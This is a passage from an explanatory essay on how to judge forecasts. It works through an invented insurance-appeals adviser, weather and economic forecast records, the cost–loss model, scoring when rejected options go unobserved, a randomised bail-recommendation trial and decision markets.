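Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, suggest a more mundane cause. Forecasters adjusted the probability indirectly, by changing the description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated 5% and 25% as nearly the same. Human forecasters also rarely changed anything more than six days ahead, yet the eight-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain too, averaging 26.5% when it rained 21.3% of the time. A wish to please viewers is therefore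 unlikely to explain the whole error, although a company whose viewers forgive false alarms has little reason to repair the software. The diagram shows that the forecasts overstated the chance of rain, but it can't be used to determine why.

Local television is a cruder example. The World's *bad weather* (2013) describes how a Missouri schoolgirl, Stefanie Eggleston, and her father recorded the ten o'clock news on every local network for seven months. When a Kansas City forecaster gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time, according to a passage from Silver's book that a reader posted on Econlib (2014).

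Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, found the opposite bias in two media forecasters in Oklahoma City, who both underestimated the chance of rain. When they said 0%, it rained about 12% of the time. In forecasts for a week ahead, it rained slightly more often after one forecaster said 0% than after the same forecaster said 20%.

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) later examined almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010, far more than the earlier study. In the warmer half of the year, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were 0.6 points too wet on average, down from 6.4 in the earlier study. In the colder half they were 3.2 points too wet, up from 1.4. The later study used 734 weather stations instead of 42 places, so differences in location may explain some of the change.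 The government's National Weather Service's next-day forecasts were 2 to 3 points too dry. This may be partly because its website didn't display a 0% chance and seldom displayed 10%, and the researchers counted a blank as zero.

### What a calibrated adviser may still lack

An adviser that tells all 200 clients "34%" has a perfect reliability diagram, with a single point where the diagonal crosses the base-rate line. Its ECE is 0, compared with 0.09 for the AI, so a ranking by calibration would put this adviser first. But the adviser can't distinguish a hopeless appeal from a near-certain one, and its Brier score is worse than the AI's.

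*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives an even starker example, in which it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

A point on the diagonal can also hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose that, of the 60 clients who heard "50%", the insurer had refused 30 over missing paperwork and 30 because it considered the treatment experimental. If 24 of the paperwork appeals and 6 of the others succeeded, the group won half the time. But the 50% estimate was 30 points too low for the paperwork appeals and 30 points too high for the others.

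Weather records contain milder versions. In *TWC Southeast*, a table from the 2008–2010 data, a 30% forecast from The Weather Channel preceded rain 32% of the time overall, but 35% of the time when made seven days ahead and 23% when made eight or nine days ahead. An evaluator can address this by drawing a separate diagram for each kind of case that matters to users. Each diagram contains fewer cases and has wider error bars, so an evaluator with 200 appeals can draw only a few.

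One limitation of calibration tests is that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass them in the long run, whatever happens. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by treating forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the outcomes. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can lose badly. If Nature makes the event happen whenever the rule gives less than 50%, and prevents it otherwise, every forecast is on the wrong side. The forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts partly at random, so that Nature can't exploit them.

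Very little randomness is enough. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* sets out a method that only ever has to choose between two neighbouring percentages. The idea works roughly like this for an adviser that never reads a claim:

1. The adviser keeps a record for each percentage it might state, with the results of the clients who heard it.
2. If some percentage has matched its results so far, the adviser states that one.
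3. Otherwise, it looks for two neighbours, such as 30% and 31%, where the lower has proved too low and the higher too high. Such a pair must exist, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low.
4. It picks one of the two at random, favouring the one whose record is less far out.

If the client wins, the result improves the record of 31% or worsens that of 30%, depending on which the adviser picked. If she loses, the effects are reversed. With the right odds in step 4, the expected gain and loss nearly cancel in both cases, so Nature can't do much damage by choosing either outcome. Over a long run, the errors shrink to about the spacing between the percentages, which the adviser can make arbitrarily small.

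The theorem shows that calibration is not proof of expertise, although nobody is likely to sell such an adviser and we can infer little from the guarantee about a test with 200 cases. Foster and Hart conclude that we should test forecasters by their Brier score, which also depends on how well they sort the cases. They also prove that a forecaster can become calibrated without losing that ability, by correcting each forecast as results come in. For the insurance adviser, the simplest correction would be to replace "90%" with the share of earlier "90%" clients who had won, and to update the figure after every decision.

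## When does an accurate forecast make good advice?

A client who hears that her appeal has a 50% chance of success still has to decide whether to file it, however good her adviser's Brier score is. In a 1993 essay, Murphy distinguished three ways a weather forecast can be good. It has consistency if it matches what the forecaster thinks, quality if it matches what happens, and value if it helps someone make a better decision.

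Consistency affects both quality and value. Suppose a human adviser rightly believes that an appeal has a 70% chance of success but says 90% because clients like high numbers. The exaggeration lowers the forecast's quality, worsening its expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25. It also lowers the forecast's value if it persuades a client to file an appeal that isn't worth its cost. Proper scoring rules encourage consistency, but evaluators can seldom check it because they see only the stated figure.

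An accurate forecast can have little value. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The group also describes a weather model that correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. That forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, yet it could be very useful to someone writing the public forecast.

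### When an appeal is worth filing

Since the 1920s, meteorologists have studied such questions with the cost–loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, explains for users of the European Centre's forecasts. Suppose a council has to decide whether to grit a road tonight. Gritting costs C whatever the weather does. An untreated road costs the council L if it freezes and nothing if it doesn't. With a probability p of ice, leaving the road alone costs p × L on average, so the council should grit when

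p × L > C, or p > C/L

The same reasoning works for an appeal. The client pays C to file and receives B if she wins, which has probability p. She gains p × B − C on average, so she should appeal when p > C/B. For a claim worth $1,000, she needs a chance above 30% if the appeal costs $300, and above 60% if it costs $600. If an accurate forecast gives a 50% chance, a client should therefore appeal at $300 but not at $600.

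Sometimes the cost depends on the result. A more general version of the rule covers this:

threshold = loss if the appeal fails / (loss if it fails + net gain if it succeeds)

At a cost of $300, the threshold is 300/(300 + 700), or 30% again. If the insurer refunded $200 of her costs after a win, the threshold would fall to 300/(300 + 900), or 25%.

Richardson measures losses and gains in utility instead of money, so the formula can include hours of paperwork, worry and dislike of risk. A cautious council grits its roads at a lower probability of ice, because gritting is the safe option. Filing is the risky option for the client, so if she is cautious, she needs a higher probability of success before she files.

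### The value of the advice at different costs

The invented adviser told 100 clients they had a 20% chance of winning their appeals, and 10 of them won. Of the 60 clients told 50%, 30 won, and of the 40 told 90%, 28 won. We know every outcome because all the clients appealed. Normally, an evaluator wouldn't know whether clients who didn't appeal would have won.

Suppose each claim is worth $1,000, each appeal costs $300, and clients follow the rule. Those who heard 50% or 90% appeal. That makes 100 appeals and 58 wins, for a total gain of $58,000 − $30,000 = $28,000. If everyone had appealed, the gain would have been $68,000 − $60,000 = $8,000. With perfect foresight, only the 68 winners would have filed, and they would have gained $700 each, or $47,600. Relative value compares these figures:

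relative value = (gain with the forecast − best gain without it) / (gain with perfect foresight − best gain without it)

= (28,000 − 8,000) / (47,600 − 8,000) = 0.51

The best gain without the forecast comes from having either everyone or nobody appeal, whichever is better. A relative value of 1 means the forecast was as good as perfect foresight, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means clients would have done better without it. Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, derived the formula for any choice between two actions with two possible outcomes. The formula scores the recommendation separately from the probability.

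| Cost of an appeal | Who appeals | Gain with the adviser | Best gain without it | Gain with perfect foresight | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | Everyone | $38,000 | $38,000 | $57,800 | 0 |
| $300 | 50% and 90% groups | $28,000 | $8,000 | $47,600 | 0.51 |
| $600 | 90% group | $4,000 | $0 | $27,200 | 0.15 |
| $800 | 90% group | −$4,000 | $0 | $13,600 | −0.29 |

At $800, a client needs a chance above 80% to justify filing. The clients who heard 90% file, but they win only 70% of the time. At $150, the advice does no harm, but the clients who heard 20% all file even though their true rate of 10% doesn't justify the cost. If the adviser had told them 10%, the total gain would have been $5,000 higher.

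We can plot the relative value for the whole range of costs:

```
Relative value
 0.5 |              o  o  o
 0.4 |                       o
 0.3 |                          o
 0.2 |                             o  o
 0.1 |                                   o  o
 0.0 |--o--o--o--------------------------------o--------------o---
-0.1 |                                            o
-0.2 |
-0.3 |                                               o
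-0.4 |
-0.5 |
-0.6 |                                                  o
               200         400         600         800        1,000
                     Cost of an appeal (dollars)
```

The curve keeps falling to about −1.2 just below $900. Above $900 it returns to zero, because even a client who heard a 90% forecast stays at home.

The loss at $800 is less certain than it looks in the table. It depends on 28 wins among 40 people, and chance commonly moves that count by about three in either direction, which changes the total by about $3,000. These results are strong evidence that 90% was too high, but the true rate could still be 80%, and at that rate clients facing this cost would break even. An evaluator therefore often needs more cases to show that advice harms a particular group than to show that a percentage is wrong.

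Richardson finds curves of a similar shape for real forecasts. One covers yes-or-no forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than a millimetre of rain in a day. Users whose cost of acting was about 30% of their possible loss got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, while those with a ratio above 60% or below 20% got none. When the European Centre issued probabilities instead, and each user acted at their own threshold, everyone gained more and the forecasts helped a much wider range of users.

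A yes-or-no forecast is most valuable to users whose cost–loss ratio equals the base rate. Its relative value to them equals Peirce's measure, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which was 0.523 for Finley's tornado forecasts. Although Finley's warnings had a Brier skill of −0.90, someone who could protect a barn for 1.8% of its value would have got about half the benefit of perfect forecasts. Anyone whose ratio was between about 0.9% and 28% would have gained by heeding the warnings.

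### What an average score conceals

The appeals adviser's Brier skill score was 0.22. By Richardson's interpretation, this equals the overall value of the forecasts to a set of users whose cost–loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. We can check this by working out the gains for every cost from $0 to $1,000. On average, the 200 clients gain $4,940 more with the adviser's figures than they could have without them. Perfect foresight would have gained them $22,440 more, and 4,940/22,440 = 0.22.

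Clients whose appeals cost between $700 and $900 lose by following this adviser, and their losses exactly cancel the gains of clients whose appeals cost between $500 and $700. The skill score is still well above zero because clients with lower costs gain too. A developer who looked only at the average would not notice that the adviser harms some clients.

Real users' cost–loss ratios are seldom spread so evenly. Richardson collects estimated ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02–0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Users with low ratios benefit more from forecasts of rare events than the Brier skill scores suggest. For heavy rain, which occurred in about 2% of cases, the European Centre's forecasts had a skill score of only 0.06, but users with very low ratios got about 60% of the benefit of perfect forecasts.

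A forecaster with a better Brier score can be worth less to a particular client. The rival who quoted each insurer's own rate, 10% or 58%, scored slightly better than the adviser. But when an appeal costs $600, clients who hear 58% don't appeal, so the rival's forecasts gain them nothing. The adviser gains these clients $4,000 by identifying a group that wins 70% of the time. Murphy warned of such reversals when he wrote that a forecast's value may not rise steadily with its quality unless we measure quality in more than one way.

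Calibration protects clients from some of this harm. If 70% of the people who hear "70%" win, their average gain from appealing is $700 minus the cost, and under the rule they appeal only when this is positive. The same holds for every other percentage, so if all clients face the same cost, whatever it is, following the rule leaves them at least as well off on average as if everyone or nobody appealed. If the adviser had said 10%, 50% and 70%, clients with $800 costs would not have appealed and would have lost nothing.

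The guarantee can fail if costs differ within a group. Suppose again that, among the 60 clients who heard "50%", 24 of the 30 paperwork appeals succeeded but only 6 of the 30 appeals over experimental treatment did. If each experimental-treatment appeal costs $400 because it needs a specialist's report, those 30 clients would still file under the rule. They would spend $12,000 and recover $6,000, even though the 50% forecast was perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole. A developer should check calibration separately among clients who face similar costs.

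### Forecast errors and profits

Economists noticed a similar problem with paid forecasts. Firms buy professional forecasts even when a naive model does about as well by the usual error statistics. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, found that these statistics were only very weakly related to the profits people could make from the forecasts. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, report that larger errors often went with higher profits in the interest-rate forecasts Leitch and Tanner studied. Profit did track how often a forecast got the direction of change right.

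A more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a price is 100 today and will be 102 next month. One forecaster predicts 99 and another predicts 110. The first forecast has the smaller error, but a trader who believes it sells and loses 2, while a trader who believes the second buys and gains 2.

Dorfman and McIntosh compared choosing forecasters by accuracy with choosing them by profit. They had three sets of quarterly hog price forecasts, two from statistical models and one from experts at the University of Missouri. Each quarter from 1977 to 1992, they traded one contract on the advice of whichever source had the best record over the previous year. Choosing by squared error earned an average of $341, and choosing by past profit earned $669. But individual results varied by over $2,000, and 64 quarters are too few to be confident about a difference of that size.

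Granger and Pesaran (1996) proposed judging forecasts by their average realised value to the decision maker. In *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, they observed that textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned this approach, though meteorologists had kept using it. In *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, Granger and Machina (2006) found that squared error is the right measure only for people with a restrictive and not very realistic set of preferences.

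A profit figure isn't a neutral grade either, because it depends on the trading rule, the size of the trades and the trader's attitude to risk. Dorfman and McIntosh regard this as an advantage, since a forecast is worth different amounts to different people. But an AI adviser has many users, and its developer doesn't know their costs. A proper score together with value curves is probably a better report than one figure for "benefit to users", which would conceal an assumption about who those users are.

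### Should the adviser state a probability or recommend an action?

An adviser could give the client a percentage and leave the decision to her, or it could simply tell her to appeal. If it recommends without asking about her costs, it has to assume them. Suppose the invented adviser says "appeal" to everyone it gives a chance of at least 50%, and they all do as they are told:

| Cost of an appeal | Clients apply their own threshold | Clients follow the fixed recommendation | Own threshold, corrected percentages |
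|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $38,000 | $43,000 | $43,000 |
| $300 | $28,000 | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| $600 | $4,000 | −$2,000 | $4,000 |
| $800 | −$4,000 | −$22,000 | $0 |

The fixed recommendation does well for people with low costs. At $150 it does better than the percentages because it keeps clients from relying on the overstated 20%, but at $800 it does very badly. Corrected percentages do at least as well as either alternative at all four costs.

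Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks whether developers should build such preferences into the training itself. A developer who assumes that every appeal costs $300 could penalise the model more heavily for missing a winning appeal, which forgoes $700, than for backing a losing one, which wastes $300. With weights of 7 to 3, the best output for a true chance of 30% is

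(7 × 0.3) / (7 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7) = 0.5

An ordinary 50% cut-off then gives the right decision at that cost. But the output is no longer a probability, and a client with different costs who reads it as one will overestimate her chances.

If a model could learn every difference between cases, a developer could convert its output back into a probability without losing information. But limited data and model size mean that some differences go unlearned, and Gans proves that, under certain assumptions, building in preferences weakens the incentive to learn them. Suppose a model trained for plain probabilities sorts 200 appeals into two groups of 100, with a 10% chance of success in one and 58% in the other, while a preference-weighted model sorts them into groups with chances of 30% and 38%. Both models can be perfectly calibrated. If each appeal costs $400 to file, the first model's clients gain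 $18,000 by filing the 100 stronger appeals. The second model's clients never see a chance above the 40% needed to break even, so nobody files. Adjusting the threshold later can't help, because the model's output no longer separates the 10% appeals from the 58% ones.

The proof covers yes-or-no outcomes and assumes that the weighting reduces the reward for learning. Gans shows that this assumption can fail with some common weights, in which case building in preferences might make the model more informative. The paper contains no experiments, but it cites work by Autor and colleagues in which adjusting decisions after training outperformed weighted training.

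Meteorologists have sometimes deliberately overstated the risk of an event, such as fog at an airport, when failing to forecast it would be very costly. The verification group accepts that this may be justified. An accurate forecast of 10% would work just as well if the airport knew to act at 5%, but then the user has to decide how to act on the probability, and may do so badly. Gans describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received calibrated probabilities from an AI. The radiologists knew the probabilities were reliable, yet many overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own.

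Gans therefore extends the model to include the effort of using a forecast. Building in preferences can then be the better design if the effort it saves is worth more to users than the information it loses. This holds only if users can't simplify the forecast themselves and nobody does it for them. A developer can often avoid the trade-off by training the AI model to give accurate probabilities and adding a separate step that turns each one into a recommendation.

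RLHF doesn't usually separate these steps. Gans treats it as a way to build one set of preferences into everything a model writes, which works well if the reward is accurate and everyone wants the same thing. If the raters cared about money and hardly minded paperwork, an adviser trained on their choices would tend to recommend appealing, even to a client who would gladly give up $1,000 to avoid six months of letters.

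For the separate step, the adviser needs the client's own threshold and can ask for it without listing the appeal's drawbacks: "How likely would success have to be for this appeal to be worth the trouble to you?" Her answer may be rough, but it reflects the hours and the worry, which the adviser has no other way to weigh. If she says 60% and the calibrated estimate is 50%, the adviser should recommend against appealing and tell her both numbers in case she wants to reconsider.

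## How is advice scored when the rejected option is never tried?

Advice can affect which outcomes we observe, which makes some of it impossible to score. Suppose an adviser predicts that a client would lose an insurance appeal, and she decides not to file it. The insurer never rules on the appeal, so nobody can check the adviser's forecast that she would lose. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Meteorologists don't have it when they score rain forecasts, because they can see whether it rained regardless of what they predicted.

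So far, all 200 clients of the invented adviser have appealed regardless of what they heard. Suppose instead that the 100 who heard "20%" decide not to appeal because of it.

| Who appeals | Appeals decided | Share won | Adviser's Brier score | Base-rate score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 34% | 0.175 | 0.2244 | 0.22 |
| Only those told 50% or 90% | 100 | 58% | 0.25 | 0.2436 | −0.03 |

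The claims and the forecasts are the same in both rows. In the second, the squared errors total 15 for the 50% group and 10 for the 90% group, for an average of 25/100 = 0.25. This is slightly worse than the score of a rival who tells everybody 58%, so the adviser seems to have no skill. But it was mostly skilled at recognising weak claims, and the record no longer includes the 100 people it discouraged, 90 of whom would have lost.

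An adviser's mistakes can go undetected in the same way. The discouraged clients had a 10% chance, but because none of them appealed, a developer can't discover that the 20% estimate was too high. The record would look the same if the adviser had wrongly discouraged 100 people with excellent claims.

### Letting a few appeals go ahead

The evaluator can recover the missing score by occasionally letting chance override the advice. Suppose ten of the 100 discouraged clients, drawn by lot, appeal anyway. On average, one of the ten wins and nine lose, so their squared errors add up to 0.64 + 9 × 0.04 = 1. Each of them stands for ten clients, so we count that total ten times:

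(10 × 1 + 15 + 10) / 200 = 0.175

This is the score the adviser would have received if all 200 had appealed. The same weights restore the base rate, since (10 × 1 + 58)/200 is 34%.

The method is called inverse probability weighting. The evaluator divides each observed error by the probability that the case had of being observed:

estimated score = (1/n) × Σ (squared error / probability of filing)

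The sum covers only the appeals that clients filed, while n counts all clients. The error for a client with a one-in-ten chance of filing counts ten times if she files and not at all if she doesn't, so on average it counts once. The same weights work for the logarithmic score or for the money clients gained.

Being right on average is some way from being right in a particular draw, though. With ten lottery appeals, the results vary like this:

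| Winners among the ten | How often this happens | Estimated Brier score | Estimated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.145 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 41% | 0.175 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.205 | 0.14 |
| 3 or more | 6% | 0.235 or more | 0.05 or less |

Every extra winner counts as ten people and raises the score by 0.03, which is more than half of the adviser's true advantage over the base rate. If the evaluator drew only one client, that client would have a weight of 100, and the estimate would be 0.445 if she won and 0.145 if she lost. Over many draws the estimates would average 0.175, but no single estimate would be close to that.

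A bigger lottery gives a steadier estimate but costs more. When a claim is worth $1,000 and an appeal costs $300, a client with a 10% chance of winning loses $200 on average by filing, so the ten extra appeals cost about $2,000 in total. It would be fair for the developer to cover the filing costs, since the developer wants the information.

### When clients choose for themselves

Some discouraged clients will appeal without any lottery, but giving their results extra weight instead of running one can overstate how often the others would have won. Suppose ten of the 100 had a strong letter from their doctor, which made them more likely both to appeal and to win.

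| Discouraged clients | Number | Would win if they appealed | Appealed | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a letter | 10 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Without a letter | 90 | 5 | 18 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 26 | 5 |

An evaluator who knows nothing about the letters would give all 26 appeals the same weight, 100/26, and conclude that about 19 of the 100 clients would have won. The adviser's figure of 20% would then look almost perfectly calibrated, although it was twice the true rate of 10%.

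If the log records which clients had letters, the evaluator can weight those with and without letters separately. Eight of the ten clients with letters appealed, so each counts as 1.25 clients. Of the other 90, 18 appealed, so each counts as 5. That gives 4 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 10 wins, which is correct, and the Brier score returns to 0.175.

Weighting by observed choices therefore requires unconfoundedness, which means that among clients whose records look alike, those who file must have the same prospects as those who don't. The data can't confirm this, because the check would need the results of appeals that nobody filed. Weighting also requires overlap, which means that every kind of client must have some chance of filing. If nobody without a letter had appealed, no weight could have made the score represent those 90 people. A lottery guarantees both conditions because the evaluator sets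 the probabilities. Ordinary chat logs come with no such guarantee, and clients know a good deal about their own claims that they never type.

### Judges with and without a risk score

Courts can't reasonably set bail at random, but researchers can randomise whether a judge sees the advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature alone or to demand cash bail. Researchers can later check whether someone released on a signature committed a new crime, but they can't observe what someone given cash bail would have done if released on a signature.

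The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a fixed formula that uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missed court dates and new crimes. Another rule turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release. Chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation in each case, and the arrested person didn't know whether the judge had seen it. The researchers analysed 1,891 first arrests.

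Judges can make two kinds of mistake here. They can release somebody who then commits a crime, or demand cash from somebody who would have stayed out of trouble. Only the first kind appears in the records. The researchers couldn't count the unnecessary bail decisions in either group, but they could work out the difference between the groups.

Suppose 2,000 cases are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, and judges see the recommendation in only one group. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, so each contains about the same number, N, of people who would stay out of trouble if released. In this invented example, judges release 560 of these people without the recommendation and 580 with it. That leaves N − 560 unnecessary bail decisions in one group and N − 580 in the other, so the recommendation has prevented 20 of them, whatever N is. A developer could test the insurance adviser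 the same way by showing its recommendation to a random half of clients, much as the Kenyan business trial randomised access to advice. The half with more successful appeals would have missed correspondingly fewer winnable ones.

In Dane County, the recommendation changed what judges did. The counts in the team's 2024 preprint work out as follows:

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
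|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Released, though cash bail was recommended | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Demanded cash, though release was recommended | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Demanded cash, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it more often, so it would have scored well on a measure of how often people follow the advice. But the researchers found no significant change in the overall rate of wrong decisions or in either kind of mistake, and they describe the estimates as relatively precise. Some of the extra agreement was on more lenient decisions and some on harsher ones, so the share of people facing cash bail barely changed.

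Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would happen if the formula replaced the judge. No court tried that, so they could only calculate limits on the result. Only the cases where the judge and the formula disagreed matter, because where they agree they share any mistake. Judges who hadn't seen the recommendation released 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and the later conduct of these people is known. They also demanded cash from 89 people for whom it recommended release, so no one knows how those 89 would have behaved if released on a signature. The researchers calculated the comparison assuming the best and then the worst possible conduct from such people, and narrowed the range using the other half of the trial, in which judges saw the recommendation.

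Even with that uncertainty, the formula alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. Its rate of releases followed by a new crime wasn't clearly different. The comparison therefore depends on how we weigh the two mistakes. The data favour the judges if one unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better, and they didn't favour the formula at any ratio tested.

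The team gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, which was also harsher than the judges. I would hesitate to apply this result to current models, which are far more capable and could read the whole case file. The results are also interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. The study counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended if released on a signature alone, even if they pay the bail and offend anyway. A stricter test would measure whether the bail prevented an offence, but that requires assumptions that the randomisation doesn't guarantee.

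### What happens if she appeals, and what appealing changes

The doctors' letters expose an ambiguity in the adviser's percentages as well. Among the discouraged clients, those who chose to appeal won 19% of the time. If all 100 had been made to appeal, 10% would have won. In symbols,

P(win | appeals) = 19%

P(win | do(appeal)) = 10%

The upper line is conditional and gives what happens if X is done. The lower line is causal, and its "do" means that somebody sets the action from outside instead of watching who chooses it. Nobody gets paid without appealing, so an appeal raises the average discouraged client's chance of payment from 0 to 10%. A person asking for advice wants to know what her decision would change. If a client without a letter is told 19%, that figure is more than three times her actual chance.

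Ordinary scoring rewards the conditional answer. On the 26 appeals that clients chose to file, a forecast of 19% gets a Brier score of 0.155, while the causally correct 10% gets 0.164 (lower is better). A developer who trained the adviser on these results would teach it to say 19%.

A conditional forecast can differ greatly from the effect of the decision itself. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, from a company that sells AI forecasts, describes a forecast by Claude Opus 5 about a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems in the United States. The model put the chance of a billion-dollar disaster caused by AI at about 62% if the law passed and 8% if it didn't. In its reasoning, the law had only a 1.5% chance of passing, and if Congress did pass it, some terrible shock had probably come first and would account for both the law and the damage. This is sensible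 as a conditional forecast, but as advice to a legislator it would be worse than none, because it would suggest that the pause makes a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

FutureSearch now tells its forecaster to imagine being in the room with the person deciding, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The company considers the answers causal only if a particular person is deciding, supplies the context, will act soon and can't easily reverse the decision. These conditions seem reasonable, and someone deciding whether to file an appeal would often meet them. But the company supports the method with its observations of the model's reasoning and offers no test of whether the causal forecasts are accurate.

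Another approach is to ask about many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports this suggestion from people at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for a model. This approach has the same weakness as weighting the appeals by hand, because the answer will still be wrong if nobody thinks to include the doctor's letter.

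### How well models forecast the effects of an action

The best AI systems now match superforecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander writes, without giving figures, that the institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse, as if they hadn't quite grasped the idea of a condition. The people he spoke to expected gradual improvement, thought models still trailed the top superforecasters on these questions, and were working on a better test. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) found a related weakness in simpler exercises with discrete probability distributions, where language models consistently did worse on conditional distributions than on joint ones.

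The institute's own *ForecastBench-Sim* reports results, though for causal questions. It uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival nations found cities, collect taxes and fight. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and predict its state at later turns, such as whether a nation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the altered copy run. They can then score a forecast for each version. They couldn't do this with a real appeal, because the client either files or doesn't, and only the outcome of that choice can be observed.

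In pilot tests, the researchers switched one nation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models predicted the altered game better when told about the change than when not told, with average gains between 0.013 and 0.062. Their forecasts could still be poor. In one pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added an "if" that changed nothing, so the conditional wording alone didn't make its forecasts worse. When the condition was the real change of government, its score was 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

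The institute calls these pilots demonstrations. The computer players follow fixed rules, and real insurers and voters are less predictable. Luck also affects a single replay, so the change isn't the only cause of the difference between two copies of a game. The researchers suggest playing each version many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against the resulting frequencies. Stronger models may not solve the problem. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested models on these games and other tasks, and found that more capable models did worse at forecasting the range of outcomes when a quantity was growing ever faster and might suddenly collapse.

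Randomised trials are a real-world version of the replay because they try both options on similar groups of people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of recent studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked how large the effects would be. The results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers.

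Astra's mean squared error was about 39% lower than that of the simple reference, and the older GPT-5.1's was about 14% lower on the same questions. That fits the expectation of gradual improvement, although Vivalt notes that the differences between models aren't always statistically significant. The reference is also easy to beat, because it ignores what each trial was about.

For trials of this kind, I think the results are good evidence that current models have some causal knowledge. An insurance client's case is different because the trials measured average effects over whole groups and the models worked from detailed plans. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer, so a client who describes her claim in three lines will probably get a less reliable answer.

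### Why honest forecasts need some random choices

Seeing outcomes only for the chosen option can also give a forecaster a reason to lie. Economists encountered this problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. People bet on what would happen under each option, the decision maker uses the market's forecasts to choose one, and bets on the rejected options are cancelled. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this creates an incentive to lie, building on an observation by Othman and Sandholm in 2010.

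A company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever the market thinks more likely to make a profit. The last expert to bet disagrees with the market only about solar:

| Project | Market's chance of profit | Expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The market pays the trader for improving its forecast. If she is honest, she lowers the forecast chance that solar makes a profit from 2/3 to 1/3, and the company chooses wind. All solar bets are then cancelled, including hers, and she earns nothing because she had nothing to add to the wind forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she is paid for correcting the solar forecast, which she can expect to improve the Brier score by (2/3 − 1/3)² = 0.11.

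Inverse probability weighting removes the temptation to lie. The company might pick its preferred project with 95% probability and the other with 5%, then divide the expert's reward by the probability of the project it picked. Her expected reward is then the same as if the company had tried both. She still earns 0.11 for her honest report on solar, but she loses (2/5 − 0)² = 0.16 for lying about wind, leaving her with a loss of 0.05.

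Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market needs this randomness. If an option has no chance of being chosen, forecasts about it never affect anybody's reward, so experts have no reason to make them accurate. The chance can be as small as the company likes, as long as it is above zero. One time in twenty, this company has to build the project its market advised against. It could reduce that to one time in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply the rewards by a thousand whenever it built that project. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) introduces a version with the same expected payoffs in which people trade securities instead of submitting forecasts.

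If a decision maker doesn't need the probabilities, it is easier to ask a single expert for a recommendation and pay the expert according to the outcome. Chen and colleagues show that this can make an honest recommendation the expert's best choice, without any random decisions, for a decision maker who wants the highest expected value and for many others. The insurance adviser's reward could be each client's net gain. A client who doesn't appeal gains nothing, so the reward is known even when there is no appeal to observe. The adviser then does best by recommending exactly those appeals it believes are worth their cost. But if it is wrong to discourage some clients, the developer can't tell from the reward, and will still need a few of the discouraged clients, chosen at random, to appeal.

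## How do late outcomes bias the score?

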